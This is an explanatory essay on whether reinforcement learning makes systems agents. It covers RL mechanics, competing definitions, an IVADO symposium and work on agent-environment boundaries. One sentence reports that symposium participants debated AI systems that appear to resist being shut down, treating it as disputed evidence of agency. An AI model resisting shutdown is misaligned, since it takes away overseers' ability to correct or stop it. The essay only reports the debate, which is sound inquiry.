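# Whether reinforcement learning confers agency: engineering and philosophical views

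## How reinforcement learning works and why its systems are called agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what it did, and changes so that it earns more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots, and they call the resulting systems "agents". Philosophers use that word for things that act rather than merely move or react, and they disagree about whether RL produces agents in this sense. In some of these disagreements, people are using the same name for different things.

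### The loop

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, works through the example of DQN, a neural network system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games. In each cycle, DQN receives an observation, which is the pixel values that a human player would see on the screen, and produces an action, such as the equivalent of pushing the joystick left. The game then moves on a moment and returns a reward (the change in the score) and the next observation. This cycle repeats millions of times over a training run.

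The *state* is the situation at a given moment, in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what happens next under each possible action. An observation can contain less information than the state. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN takes several recent frames as input. Introductory treatments often assume that the system has access to the whole state and describe the loop in terms of states. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme for long-lived RL systems, describes it in terms of observations, which is closer to what a robot or an animal has access to.

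A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. It can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it can include some randomness. The *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions during training. In an Atari game, the scoring rules supply it. In other cases, the researchers write it themselves, and Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes it as their way of communicating what they want the system to achieve.

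A single reward is a poor guide to how well the system is doing, because an action can earn nothing now and still open the way to a great deal later. RL therefore scores behaviour by the *return*, the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

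where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one action earns 5 points at once and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for three steps and then 10 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the slower option has a return of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ and wins. With $\gamma = 0.5$ its return is 1.25 and it loses. How farsighted the trained system turns out to be thus depends partly on a number that an engineer picked. A $\gamma$ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no natural end: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

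The return is known only afterwards, so most RL systems estimate it in advance. The expected return from a state $s$, for a system that follows policy $\pi$ from there on, is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

and a *value function* is the system's running estimate of this quantity, or of the matching quantity $q_\pi(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ first. Haas separates reward from value with the case of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high value, because it is a necessary step on the way to the coffee. DQN works with the action version: for each screen its network outputs an estimate for every available action, and the policy is mostly to take the action with the highest one. How the estimates improve with experience, and whether the system also learns to predict what its actions will lead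 to, varies from one algorithm to another.

### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, each training input comes with its correct output. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the correct category gets a higher probability next time.

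RL feedback does not identify the correct output. When DQN pushes left, the feedback is a change in the score, which does not show whether pushing right would have earned more or whether pushing left will help twenty steps later. RL systems can find out only by trying other actions, so they explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one with the best current estimate.

RL also differs from supervised learning in that the system's outputs affect its later inputs. AlexNet's training images can be shuffled without changing the task, and its outputs don't affect which image comes next. DQN's next screen depends on what DQN just did, and a policy that keeps losing early never reaches the later stages of a game. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, says that a supervised learner is limited to the data its designers supply, while an RL system influences which data it collects.

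These two differences usually occur together, but not always. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem (named after slot machines), a system repeatedly picks one of several levers, each with its own unknown distribution of payouts. The feedback doesn't identify the best lever, but pulling a lever leaves the situation unchanged, so there is no later input to influence. Researchers still study bandits as part of RL. Butlin denies that systems built for them are generally agents, arguing that such a system has no use for the effects of its outputs on its inputs. Because RL includes problems that lack one of the two differences, anyone who thinks RL confers agency has to say which feature of RL confers it.

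Language models go through both kinds of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Butlin notes that this is very like supervised learning. The actual next word is the correct answer, and the model's guesses don't affect what text comes next. RL comes afterwards. The model now writes whole responses, so each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and it receives a reward for the result. In RL from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, typically by saying which of two they prefer. A second network learns to predict those judgments, and its score serves as the reward. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes the same technique as training on users' "like" and "unlike" clicks, which are one possible source of the judgments,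 but the InstructGPT developers hired people to make them. Developers also use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. A program checks the answers, and the reward can be as simple as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

### Four things called "the agent"

When an engineer reports that "the agent" learned to play Breakout, "the agent" could refer to any of several things. A claim about agency that is plausible for one of them can be silly for another.

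The word "agent" might mean the learning algorithm, as when people speak of "a Q-learning agent" after the method that DQN uses. An algorithm is an abstract procedure that can run on many machines, and it does not itself receive screen images or earn points. When Butlin suggests that artificial systems could be agents, he explicitly means particular running implementations, not algorithms.

More often the phrase means the system while it learns, when the network's weights are changing as it plays. This system acts in the loop described above, and the rewards it receives alter what it does next. At first it may only pick actions at random. DQN in this sense is a series of systems, because the engineers trained it separately on each game, and training on a new game wiped out its ability to play the old one.

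Engineers often stop training once performance is good enough and use the trained policy, which they still call an agent. It still maps screens to joystick movements, and the score still goes up and down, but the network no longer changes in response. Whether this frozen policy is an agent depends on one's theory of agency. Butlin says it is, because its outputs still result from a learning process of the right kind. He accepts that it would not be an agent under a theory that ties agency to the capacity to learn. Under that theory, the policy stopped being an agent when engineers switched learning off, even though it plays exactly as before.

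"The agent" can also mean a larger product built around a trained policy. *Agents and Environments*, part of a textbook on AI, defines an agent as a controller plus a body, which has the sensors and the parts that carry out commands. A trained policy would be only the controller. Most "AI agents" now on sale are agents in this larger sense. They combine a language model with software that calls it repeatedly, runs its commands and stores the results. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing program that *Generative to Agentic AI* discusses in connection with RL, explores the game and builds up a library of skills, using feedback and error messages to correct itself, but the language model inside it never changes. So "the agent learned from its mistakes" is true of Voyager only if "the agent" means the whole program.

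Textbooks also switch between these senses. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, divides a learning agent into parts, chiefly a "performance element" that selects actions and a "learning element" that improves it. It then notes that the preceding pages had treated the performance element as the entire agent.

### Where the word came from

*Validity Is What You Need* traces "agent" to the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and describes the simplest artificial agent as a loop of sensors, a decision process and actuators. The decision process may be a pure reflex. Control engineers had long built such devices, and according to *Intelligent Agents*, a control theorist's "controller" is the same concept as an AI researcher's "agent". AI came to the idea fairly late, because for most of the field's history researchers worked on isolated components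 such as theorem-provers and vision systems. *Intelligent Agents* names a 1987 text by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson as an influential exception. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), use of the word exploded across AI in the 1990s.

RL drew partly on the study of animals. In his 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, which introduced Q-learning, Christopher Watkins starts from behavioural ecology, where biologists could already calculate an animal's optimal policy, and asks how the animal might learn one from experience. He argues that Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical form of the loop of states, actions and rewards, are a general model of an animal's choices in its environment. A reader of the thesis might naturally have pictured an animal in the role that a program would later fill.

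By 1996, "agent" had become part of how RL was defined. In a survey from that year, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore define RL as the problem an agent faces when it must learn how to behave by trial and error in a changing environment. Haas points out that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a set of methods for solving it and the research field that studies both. The 1996 definition makes the agent part of the problem, so any system built to solve that problem is called an agent, however simple it is inside.

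Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* made this usage standard. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls it the field's premier introductory text and quotes the key passage, which defines the agent as the "learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Sutton and Barto explain that they prefer "agent", "environment" and "action" to the engineers' "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because a wider audience understands them. This choice doesn't imply that the system has intentions, an inner life or anything else a controller lacks. "Agent" here names a role in the loop, much as "buyer" names a role in a sale that a person, a company or a piece of software can fill.

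Russell and Norvig count anything as an agent if someone can view it as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. They call the notion a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =". They don't call this description false, but say it would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

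Some RL researchers want the term "agent" to mean more. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field models environments carefully but treats the agent as little more than a means of delivering a solution. It proposes making RL the scientific study of agents. This criticism fits the textbook definition, which specifies the agent almost entirely by what it exchanges with its environment.

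DQN fills the agent's role in the loop from the first step of training, when its joystick movements are still random. After training, the frozen policy has left that role because it no longer learns from reward, but everything it does on the screen results from what it learned there. Does filling the role, or having been trained in it, make a system an agent in any further sense?

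## What engineers and philosophers are each asking

Whether DQN is an agent in some further sense depends partly on why someone is asking. Engineers mostly want a description that helps them build a system, predict its behavior or decide how closely to supervise it. Philosophers ask what makes anything an agent, and whether something that qualifies could deserve blame or have interests that count morally. A definition that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

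### Definitions made for a job

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate the harms of systems that act with less and less human direction. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, without drawing a line between agents and everything else. *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it behaves as if it were designed or trained for a particular measurable objective. *Long-term planning* covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions about the distant future.

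Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. They also discuss factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator. They call these robots autonomous but say the robots lack agency because they affect only what their makers intended, such as the product on the line.

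In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so that rules can be stricter for some systems than for others. The autonomy scale, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, a system that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system with comprehensive control of a simulated environment scores E.3, the same as one with only constrained impact on the physical world, so DQN could control an Atari game completely and still score no higher than E.3. The same language model can get very different scores depending on the tools that developers attach to it. The scales don't require mental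 states like ours. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about it that resemble a person's.

Foster (2026) gives a stricter definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Foster thinks that computer science has good concepts for programs whose behaviour someone specified in advance, but poor ones for programs that work out what to do as they run. He describes an agent by four components, $(G, \Pi, M, E)$: a goal $G$, which may be vague or change over time; a "policy generator" $\Pi$, which produces courses of action while the system is running; a memory $M$ that persists between interactions; and an interface $E$, the actions and observations available to the agent. The definition depends mostly on $\Pi$, which has to cope with tools and situations for which nobody supplied a complete model of the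 task. Neither a language model without memory nor a robot that follows a preset path is an agent under this definition.

Foster draws the line here for a practical reason. Engineers can inspect and test a fixed policy before they deploy it, but when a system makes up its policy as it goes, they can test only the generator. He admits that learning systems complicate this distinction, since an RL system can learn behaviour that its designers didn't foresee, but surprising behaviour is not his criterion. DQN's policy is frozen, and engineers built it for one kind of task, so it seems to fail Foster's definition, although it easily meets Russell and Norvig's much looser one.

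Engineers don't have to treat this as a contradiction. Their usual method is to stipulate a meaning, make it precise enough to formalise or grade, and then measure systems against it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest, for instance, that one could estimate the complexity of a system's goals from how many steps its tasks take, compared with what people need for similar tasks. If a scale put two systems together that plainly needed different kinds of supervision, that would be a reason to change the scale. (The formalising often lags behind. Foster says outright that his four components are a conceptual breakdown and that a rigorous model is still to come.)

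### Definitions that have to survive counterexamples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard philosophical conception of agency to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. On Davidson's early view, a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose you turn on a light because you want to see and believe that the switch will help, and this alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, though not intentionally, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

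The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His mental states cause the movement he intended, but the slip happens to him and is not an action. Philosophers have been trying for decades to define "in the right way" so that it rules out such cases.

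Philosophers propose conditions for agency, then look for a case that meets them without being agency, or a case of agency that doesn't meet them. A single imaginary case, such as Davidson's climber, can cast doubt on a theory. An engineer with a scale of agency probably wouldn't be concerned if it misplaced one freak accident.

Other cases suggest that the standard theory is too strict. Many people would say that a bacterium swimming towards food is doing something, but few would say that it has beliefs. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues therefore proposed an account of minimal agency in 2009. Their minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that acts by itself in line with a goal or norm. It doesn't have to represent that goal, but it must maintain itself through its metabolism, which rules out present AI systems. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked instead what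 distinguishes persons from other agents. He thought it was the capacity to care about one's own motives, as when someone wants not to want a cigarette.

Whether DQN is an agent depends largely on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Instrumentalists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, think it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. If treating DQN as wanting points and believing that the ball is on the left predicts its next move, they see no obvious obstacle to counting it as an intentional agent. Most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who require internal states that really represent the points and the ball. Two philosophers could therefore agree on the theory of action and on what DQN does on the screen, but disagree about whether it is an agent.

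### Levels and profiles

Several recent accounts drop the idea of a single threshold for agency. At a May 2026 symposium, summarised by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mostly with adult humans, adds the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. He connects moral status and responsibility more with the upper two levels, and he advises people to ask which capacities matter for their question instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

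Writers who separate levels of agency still disagree about where current systems belong. In *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore also distinguish three kinds of agency (basic, autonomous and moral) and conclude that current AI has no genuine agency.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions, and a system's "agency profile" is its position on all five. Dung's conditions and examples would place DQN roughly like this:

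| Dimension | What it takes | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states across many situations; at a high level, choosing actions by working out the value of their outcomes | Minimal: it learns which actions pay without predicting what they lead to |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at a high level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | At least minimal: it plays continuously and learned how to play |
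| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Low: its world is virtual |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later; at higher levels, coherent long-term plans | Minimal: its training rewarded total score over time |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Absent |

The last row is closest to the standard conception, and Dung's criterion for it is demanding. Butlin argues that some RL systems act for reasons because they choose actions by predicting outcomes, but Dung counts this only as a high level of goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is also the only dimension that every agent must have. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and push things around, but it would not be an agent because it would have no goal.

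On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has diminished agency because they lack efficacy. Such a person therefore does not have more agency overall than a robot that can move boxes unaided, even if the person scores higher on the other four dimensions. Dung doesn't say that having more agency means mattering more, which would make this conclusion sound terrible. Someone asking about moral status would look at particular dimensions (perhaps intentionality) and ignore the robot's advantage.

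Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, come from both sides of the divide: Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher. They list seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours;
2. having goals or a value function, and using resources to pursue them;
3. combining these two to assign expected values to behaviours;
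4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring oneself;
6. learning from gaps between what one expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less independently.

A sponge larva has a low profile. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent", as long as everyone keeps the limits in mind. They contrast both with a grain of sand, which a current might carry along the same path as the larva.

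This list resembles a description of RL, with value functions, expected values and learning from surprises. A DQN in training has most of the listed capacities, with planning the main exception. When engineers freeze the policy, the DQN loses the sixth capacity and keeps the others, so one can use Chai and Railton's scheme to record what changed without deciding whether the DQN has stopped being an agent. They do not usually count image classifiers as agents, because these only predict and categorise.

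Authors differ on how many dimensions agency has. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* lists eight, after surveying what different disciplines count as agency and why. Philosophers who want to ground moral responsibility stress capacities such as reflection and planning. Biologists trying to explain organisms stress self-maintenance and embodiment, and AI researchers trying to build systems stress perception, action and learning. Crook then rates a video recommender trained by RL to maximise viewing time. It scores well on goal-directedness and flexibility, and very poorly on embodiment and on reflecting about its own goals. Crook thinks this combination is risky because people recognise agents largely by bodies and self-started movement, so they may not notice that the recommender is working against their considered goals, such as getting to bed on time.

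A profile can describe a system in detail without settling which properties belong in the profile. Embodiment is one of Crook's dimensions but not one of Dung's. Two lists can also use the same word differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "autonomy" to mean freedom from outside direction, while for Dung it also involves learning. Other philosophers use the word more ambitiously, to mean having ends of one's own.

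### The IVADO symposium

Sebo gave his talk on 22 May 2026 at a meeting organised by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. The political philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened the meeting by asking whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". According to Facal, the speakers often meant different things by it.

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, argued that agency in the philosophical sense has three core features: interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. AI systems have the first two, but people assign their goals. Clémence Bergerot, who uses RL in her research, also noted that people set the goals, but she was readier to credit RL with agency. Her criteria were a distinction between the agent and its environment, the capacity to influence that environment, and normativity, meaning behaviour aimed at outcomes that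 matter to the agent itself. She found each in RL in rudimentary form. Designers fix the system's boundary, goals and range of actions, so she credited it with limited degrees of agency. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, thought many of these disagreements were problems of translation. She asked researchers to spell out what they mean by a term in each setting and how they would detect it. She thought this was feasible for agency, using indicators much like those in the 2023 paper, but not for consciousness, because it has no widely accepted computational equivalent.

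Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denied that large language models are agents in any meaningful sense, and she did not think the problem was one of vocabulary. In her view they reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. More impressive behaviour would not change her mind, because she doesn't accept behaviour alone as evidence of real intentional states. Her description fits the text-prediction stage of training better than the RL that follows, though she could reply that rewarding a system for its outputs doesn't give it desires either. The audience had a similar dispute about AI systems that appear to resist being shut down. Some participants took this as a possible sign of emerging agency, and others said it didn't establish any genuine desire.

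Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, suggested starting from the practical question. If a bank wants to know how closely to supervise a trading program, it matters whether the program can place orders by itself and hardly matters whether it has beliefs. If someone instead asks whether deleting the program would wrong it, the program's access to the market is irrelevant. This seems like good advice, but it doesn't always avoid the metaphysics. If only a being with real desires can be wronged, the person asking the second question still has to find out whether the program has any.

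The speakers' positions didn't divide neatly by department. Martin set a low threshold for agency, requiring only representations of the world, goals or preferences, and the capacity to act on them. Audrey Durand, a computer scientist who works on RL, worried about her field's vocabulary. She said researchers have long talked about "training" models without confusing anyone, but words such as "wanting" and "deciding" have become riskier as systems have grown more sophisticated.

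### Two complaints

Critics often complain that engineers call a role in a feedback loop an "agent" and then draw conclusions from the name. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, makes a broad version of this complaint. It examines six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six credit the agent with control over its behaviour, but five include no one who can hold it accountable by praising it, blaming it or asking for its reasons. Timaite and Castelle think that agency is a status people grant one another in social life, and that it therefore makes no sense to speak of a model having more and more of it. They criticise Chan and colleagues for doing so. They also suspect a motive, since a company can shift blame to its neural network if the public believes that the network acted.

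In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility onto it. They compared developers with employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They chose the word "agency" to oppose the idea that developers fully control what their systems do.

A simple way to check such arguments is to replace "agent" with its stated definition. "This system pursues a measurable objective with little human involvement" reasonably supports the conclusion that someone should monitor the system, but not that its developer is blameless. The complaint is right about inferences of the second kind, but it doesn't show that the definitions are bad.

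Timaite and Castelle propose studying when people treat something as an agent. This is worth knowing, but it won't help an engineer identify which program is likely to overspend its budget. Their approach also leaves little room for Hattiangadi's worry that people are wrong to treat language models as agents, because on a purely social account, being an agent mostly means being treated as one.

Engineers can complain in turn that philosophers set requirements that no measurement could check, and this is sometimes fair. Patricia Gautrin, another speaker at the IVADO symposium, brought up the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If agency requires experience, the zombie isn't an agent, but by definition no test of its behaviour could reveal this.

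But many philosophers don't make that demand. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that even moral agency doesn't require consciousness, and that its requirements include action, a grasp of moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons. Dung leaves consciousness out of the definition of agency partly because including it would make agency as hard to investigate as consciousness is, and claims that researchers can study all five dimensions empirically. For example, psychologists test whether an animal acts with an outcome in mind by making the outcome less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. Even in the climber's case, a detailed enough record of his nervous system might show what went wrong between his intention and his hands.

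Researchers also have to decide what to measure. If one measures a factory robot's autonomy by how long it runs without an operator and another by whether it can set its own goals, they will get opposite results, and better instruments won't resolve the disagreement. Other questions are about moral judgment rather than a quantity. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether a system with an RL architecture can be genuinely responsible for what it does, meaning that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. Answering that requires both facts about the system and a standard for when blame is appropriate.

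In practice the two groups borrow from each other. Dung takes the definition of planning from Chan and colleagues, and argues for the five dimensions largely on the grounds that they are useful. Dung leaves open whether their usefulness is a sign that the account is true or is all that anyone should ask of it. On the RL side, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* followed a 2022 workshop on RL as a model of agency, which its three authors organised and which included philosophers and cognitive scientists. One of the three, David Abel, spoke on the foundations of agency in May 2026 at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, where Butlin and Sripada also gave talks, according to the programme. The computer scientist Philip Thomas asked in his talk there what RL researchers should do if their systems turn out to feel pleasure or pain, and suggested considering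 the quality of those experiences alongside the usual performance metrics.

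## The boundary: where the agent ends and its environment begins

Most of the definitions so far assume that someone can already tell the agent from its surroundings. In RL, someone has to draw that boundary before there is a problem to solve. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by David Abel and five colleagues, starts from an "interface", a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, and defines agents and environments only in relation to it. An agent is any function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment is any function that takes the history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation.

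In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, as are a person's muscles and skeleton if the framework is applied to people. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same machine, because the reward defines the agent's task.

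The rule still leaves choices about where to draw the line. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They say that in practice the line can go in different places for different purposes, and that choosing a task's states, actions and rewards fixes it. Another of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its RL agent decides only whether to search, wait or recharge, and the components that steer the robot and work its arm are outside that agent. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line can also move over time, as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

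### What changes when the line moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, worked out what depends on this choice. With an Atari player like DQN, engineers usually shrink each screen before the network receives it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which then sends small screens, or as the agent's first step in processing large ones. At the extreme that Jiang calls "boundary 0", the state is the game's entire memory, including the pseudorandom number generator that produces its chance events. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes moving the boundary the other way, so that the network's early layers fall outside the agent and only the last few remain inside.

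Moving the boundary doesn't affect what DQN does. As long as the network stays the same, it receives the same numbers, makes the same updates and moves the joystick in the same way. (Methods that rewind the game to try out alternatives are an exception, because the boundary determines what they restore.) But moving the boundary can change the true value of a state, the best possible policy and the best possible score. Under boundary 0 nothing in the game is random, so the best policy plays like someone who knows every dice roll in advance. DQN can't learn to play that way because it doesn't observe the generator. The average score of any policy stays the same wherever the boundary is, since one can estimate it by letting the policy play many times.

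Jiang's smallest example has only one possible action and can be described in two ways. In the first description, there are two equally likely situations, A and B, and the action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell them apart, so it estimates 0.5 for both, which is wrong in each. In the second description, there is a single situation and a coin toss decides whether the action earns 1 or 0, so the same estimate is exactly right. A standard theorem about such learners guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, which guarantees nothing because rewards are never negative. The learner averages 0.5 under both descriptions. So the claim that DQN misjudges a position may be true if the boundary is drawn in one place and false if it is drawn in another, even though DQN itself is the same.

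### Memory outside the agent

RL researchers usually assume that an agent's memory is entirely inside the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) tested whether the environment can serve as part of that memory. They call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that the agent made another particular observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page so that she doesn't have to remember the page number. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that one can drop without losing information about what the agent will see next.

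In their experiments, simple Q-learning systems searched for a hidden goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Each system saw only its immediate surroundings, and the researchers varied how many adjustable weights it had. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, a system with 16 weights per action earned more than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, systems with fewer than 256 weights never reached the goal. A path of random steps also helped in some cases, so the systems were not just following a trail to the end. In the last experiment, each system left a fading trail of its own, though it earned nothing for doing so. A system with 256 weights and a trail still did at least as well as a larger one without a trail.

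Martin presented this work at UMass Amherst in May 2026 and suggested that, at least for memory, the boundary is "more porous than typically assumed". The ready-made paths are fairly weak support for this, because a path that researchers draw to the goal is more like a signpost than a memory. The fading trail is better support, but its effect was statistically significant at only one of the five sizes. To measure how much memory had moved outside the agent, Martin and colleagues had to count the weights inside it, so they kept the ordinary boundary and found that useful information crosses it.

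Philosophers have had a similar argument since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps an address in his notebook, and argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that relying on a thing doesn't make it part of you. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) review this dispute and conclude that RL separates agent and environment too strictly. Alongside reward, they would add a second drive to improve the fit between agent and environment, like the drive that leads people to tidy a desk before working at it. They sketch some of the mathematics and leave its full development for later work.

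### Four conditions and a thermostat

Harutyunyan and colleagues had earlier joined Abel and colleagues in claiming more broadly that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a "reference frame". Their argument starts from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave three conditions for minimal agency. Abel and colleagues split the last condition into two and argue that, for each of the resulting four, one has to choose something before one can tell whether a system meets it.

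1. **Boundary.** The system is distinct from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing. One has to choose where the line goes.
2. **Source of action.** The system acts and does not merely undergo things. A bird flapping its wings passes, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over fails. But the verdict can depend on which variables one puts into a causal model of the scene, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, accept for their own causal test of agency.
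3. **Goal.** The system's activity answers to some goal or norm. One can describe anything as if it had a goal, including a rock that "wants" to roll downhill, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour run into the same problem.
4. **Adaptation.** The system adjusts what it does in light of the goal. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but the policy itself never changes. One has to choose which changes count.

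A frame is a set of these four choices. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, turns the heater on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. In a lenient frame, the boundary runs around the device on the wall, and the position of its switch is a variable in the causal model. Keeping the room at 20 degrees counts as a goal because treating it as one helps us predict the switch's position, and any change of output in response to a change of input counts as adaptation. The thermostat meets all four conditions, so it is an agent in this frame. A stricter frame can keep the first three choices but count only a change in the rule linking temperature to switch position as adaptation. The thermostat is not an agent in that case, because its rule never changes.

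Moving the boundary can also change whether a system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If the heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat RL in the same way, which offers one way to state the disagreement about DQN's frozen policy. By their definition, the frozen policy is usually not an agent, but the training process is.

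### Arbitrary, or relative as velocity is?

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof as next steps. Their premises also don't establish their conclusion. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that in some cases the choice of variables reverses the verdict, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims still allow for a system that meets all four conditions in every sensible frame, as people perhaps do, or one that fails at least one condition in every such frame, as bricks perhaps do. A measurement can need a frame without its result changing from frame to frame, though anyone who relies on this has to explain what makes a frame sensible.

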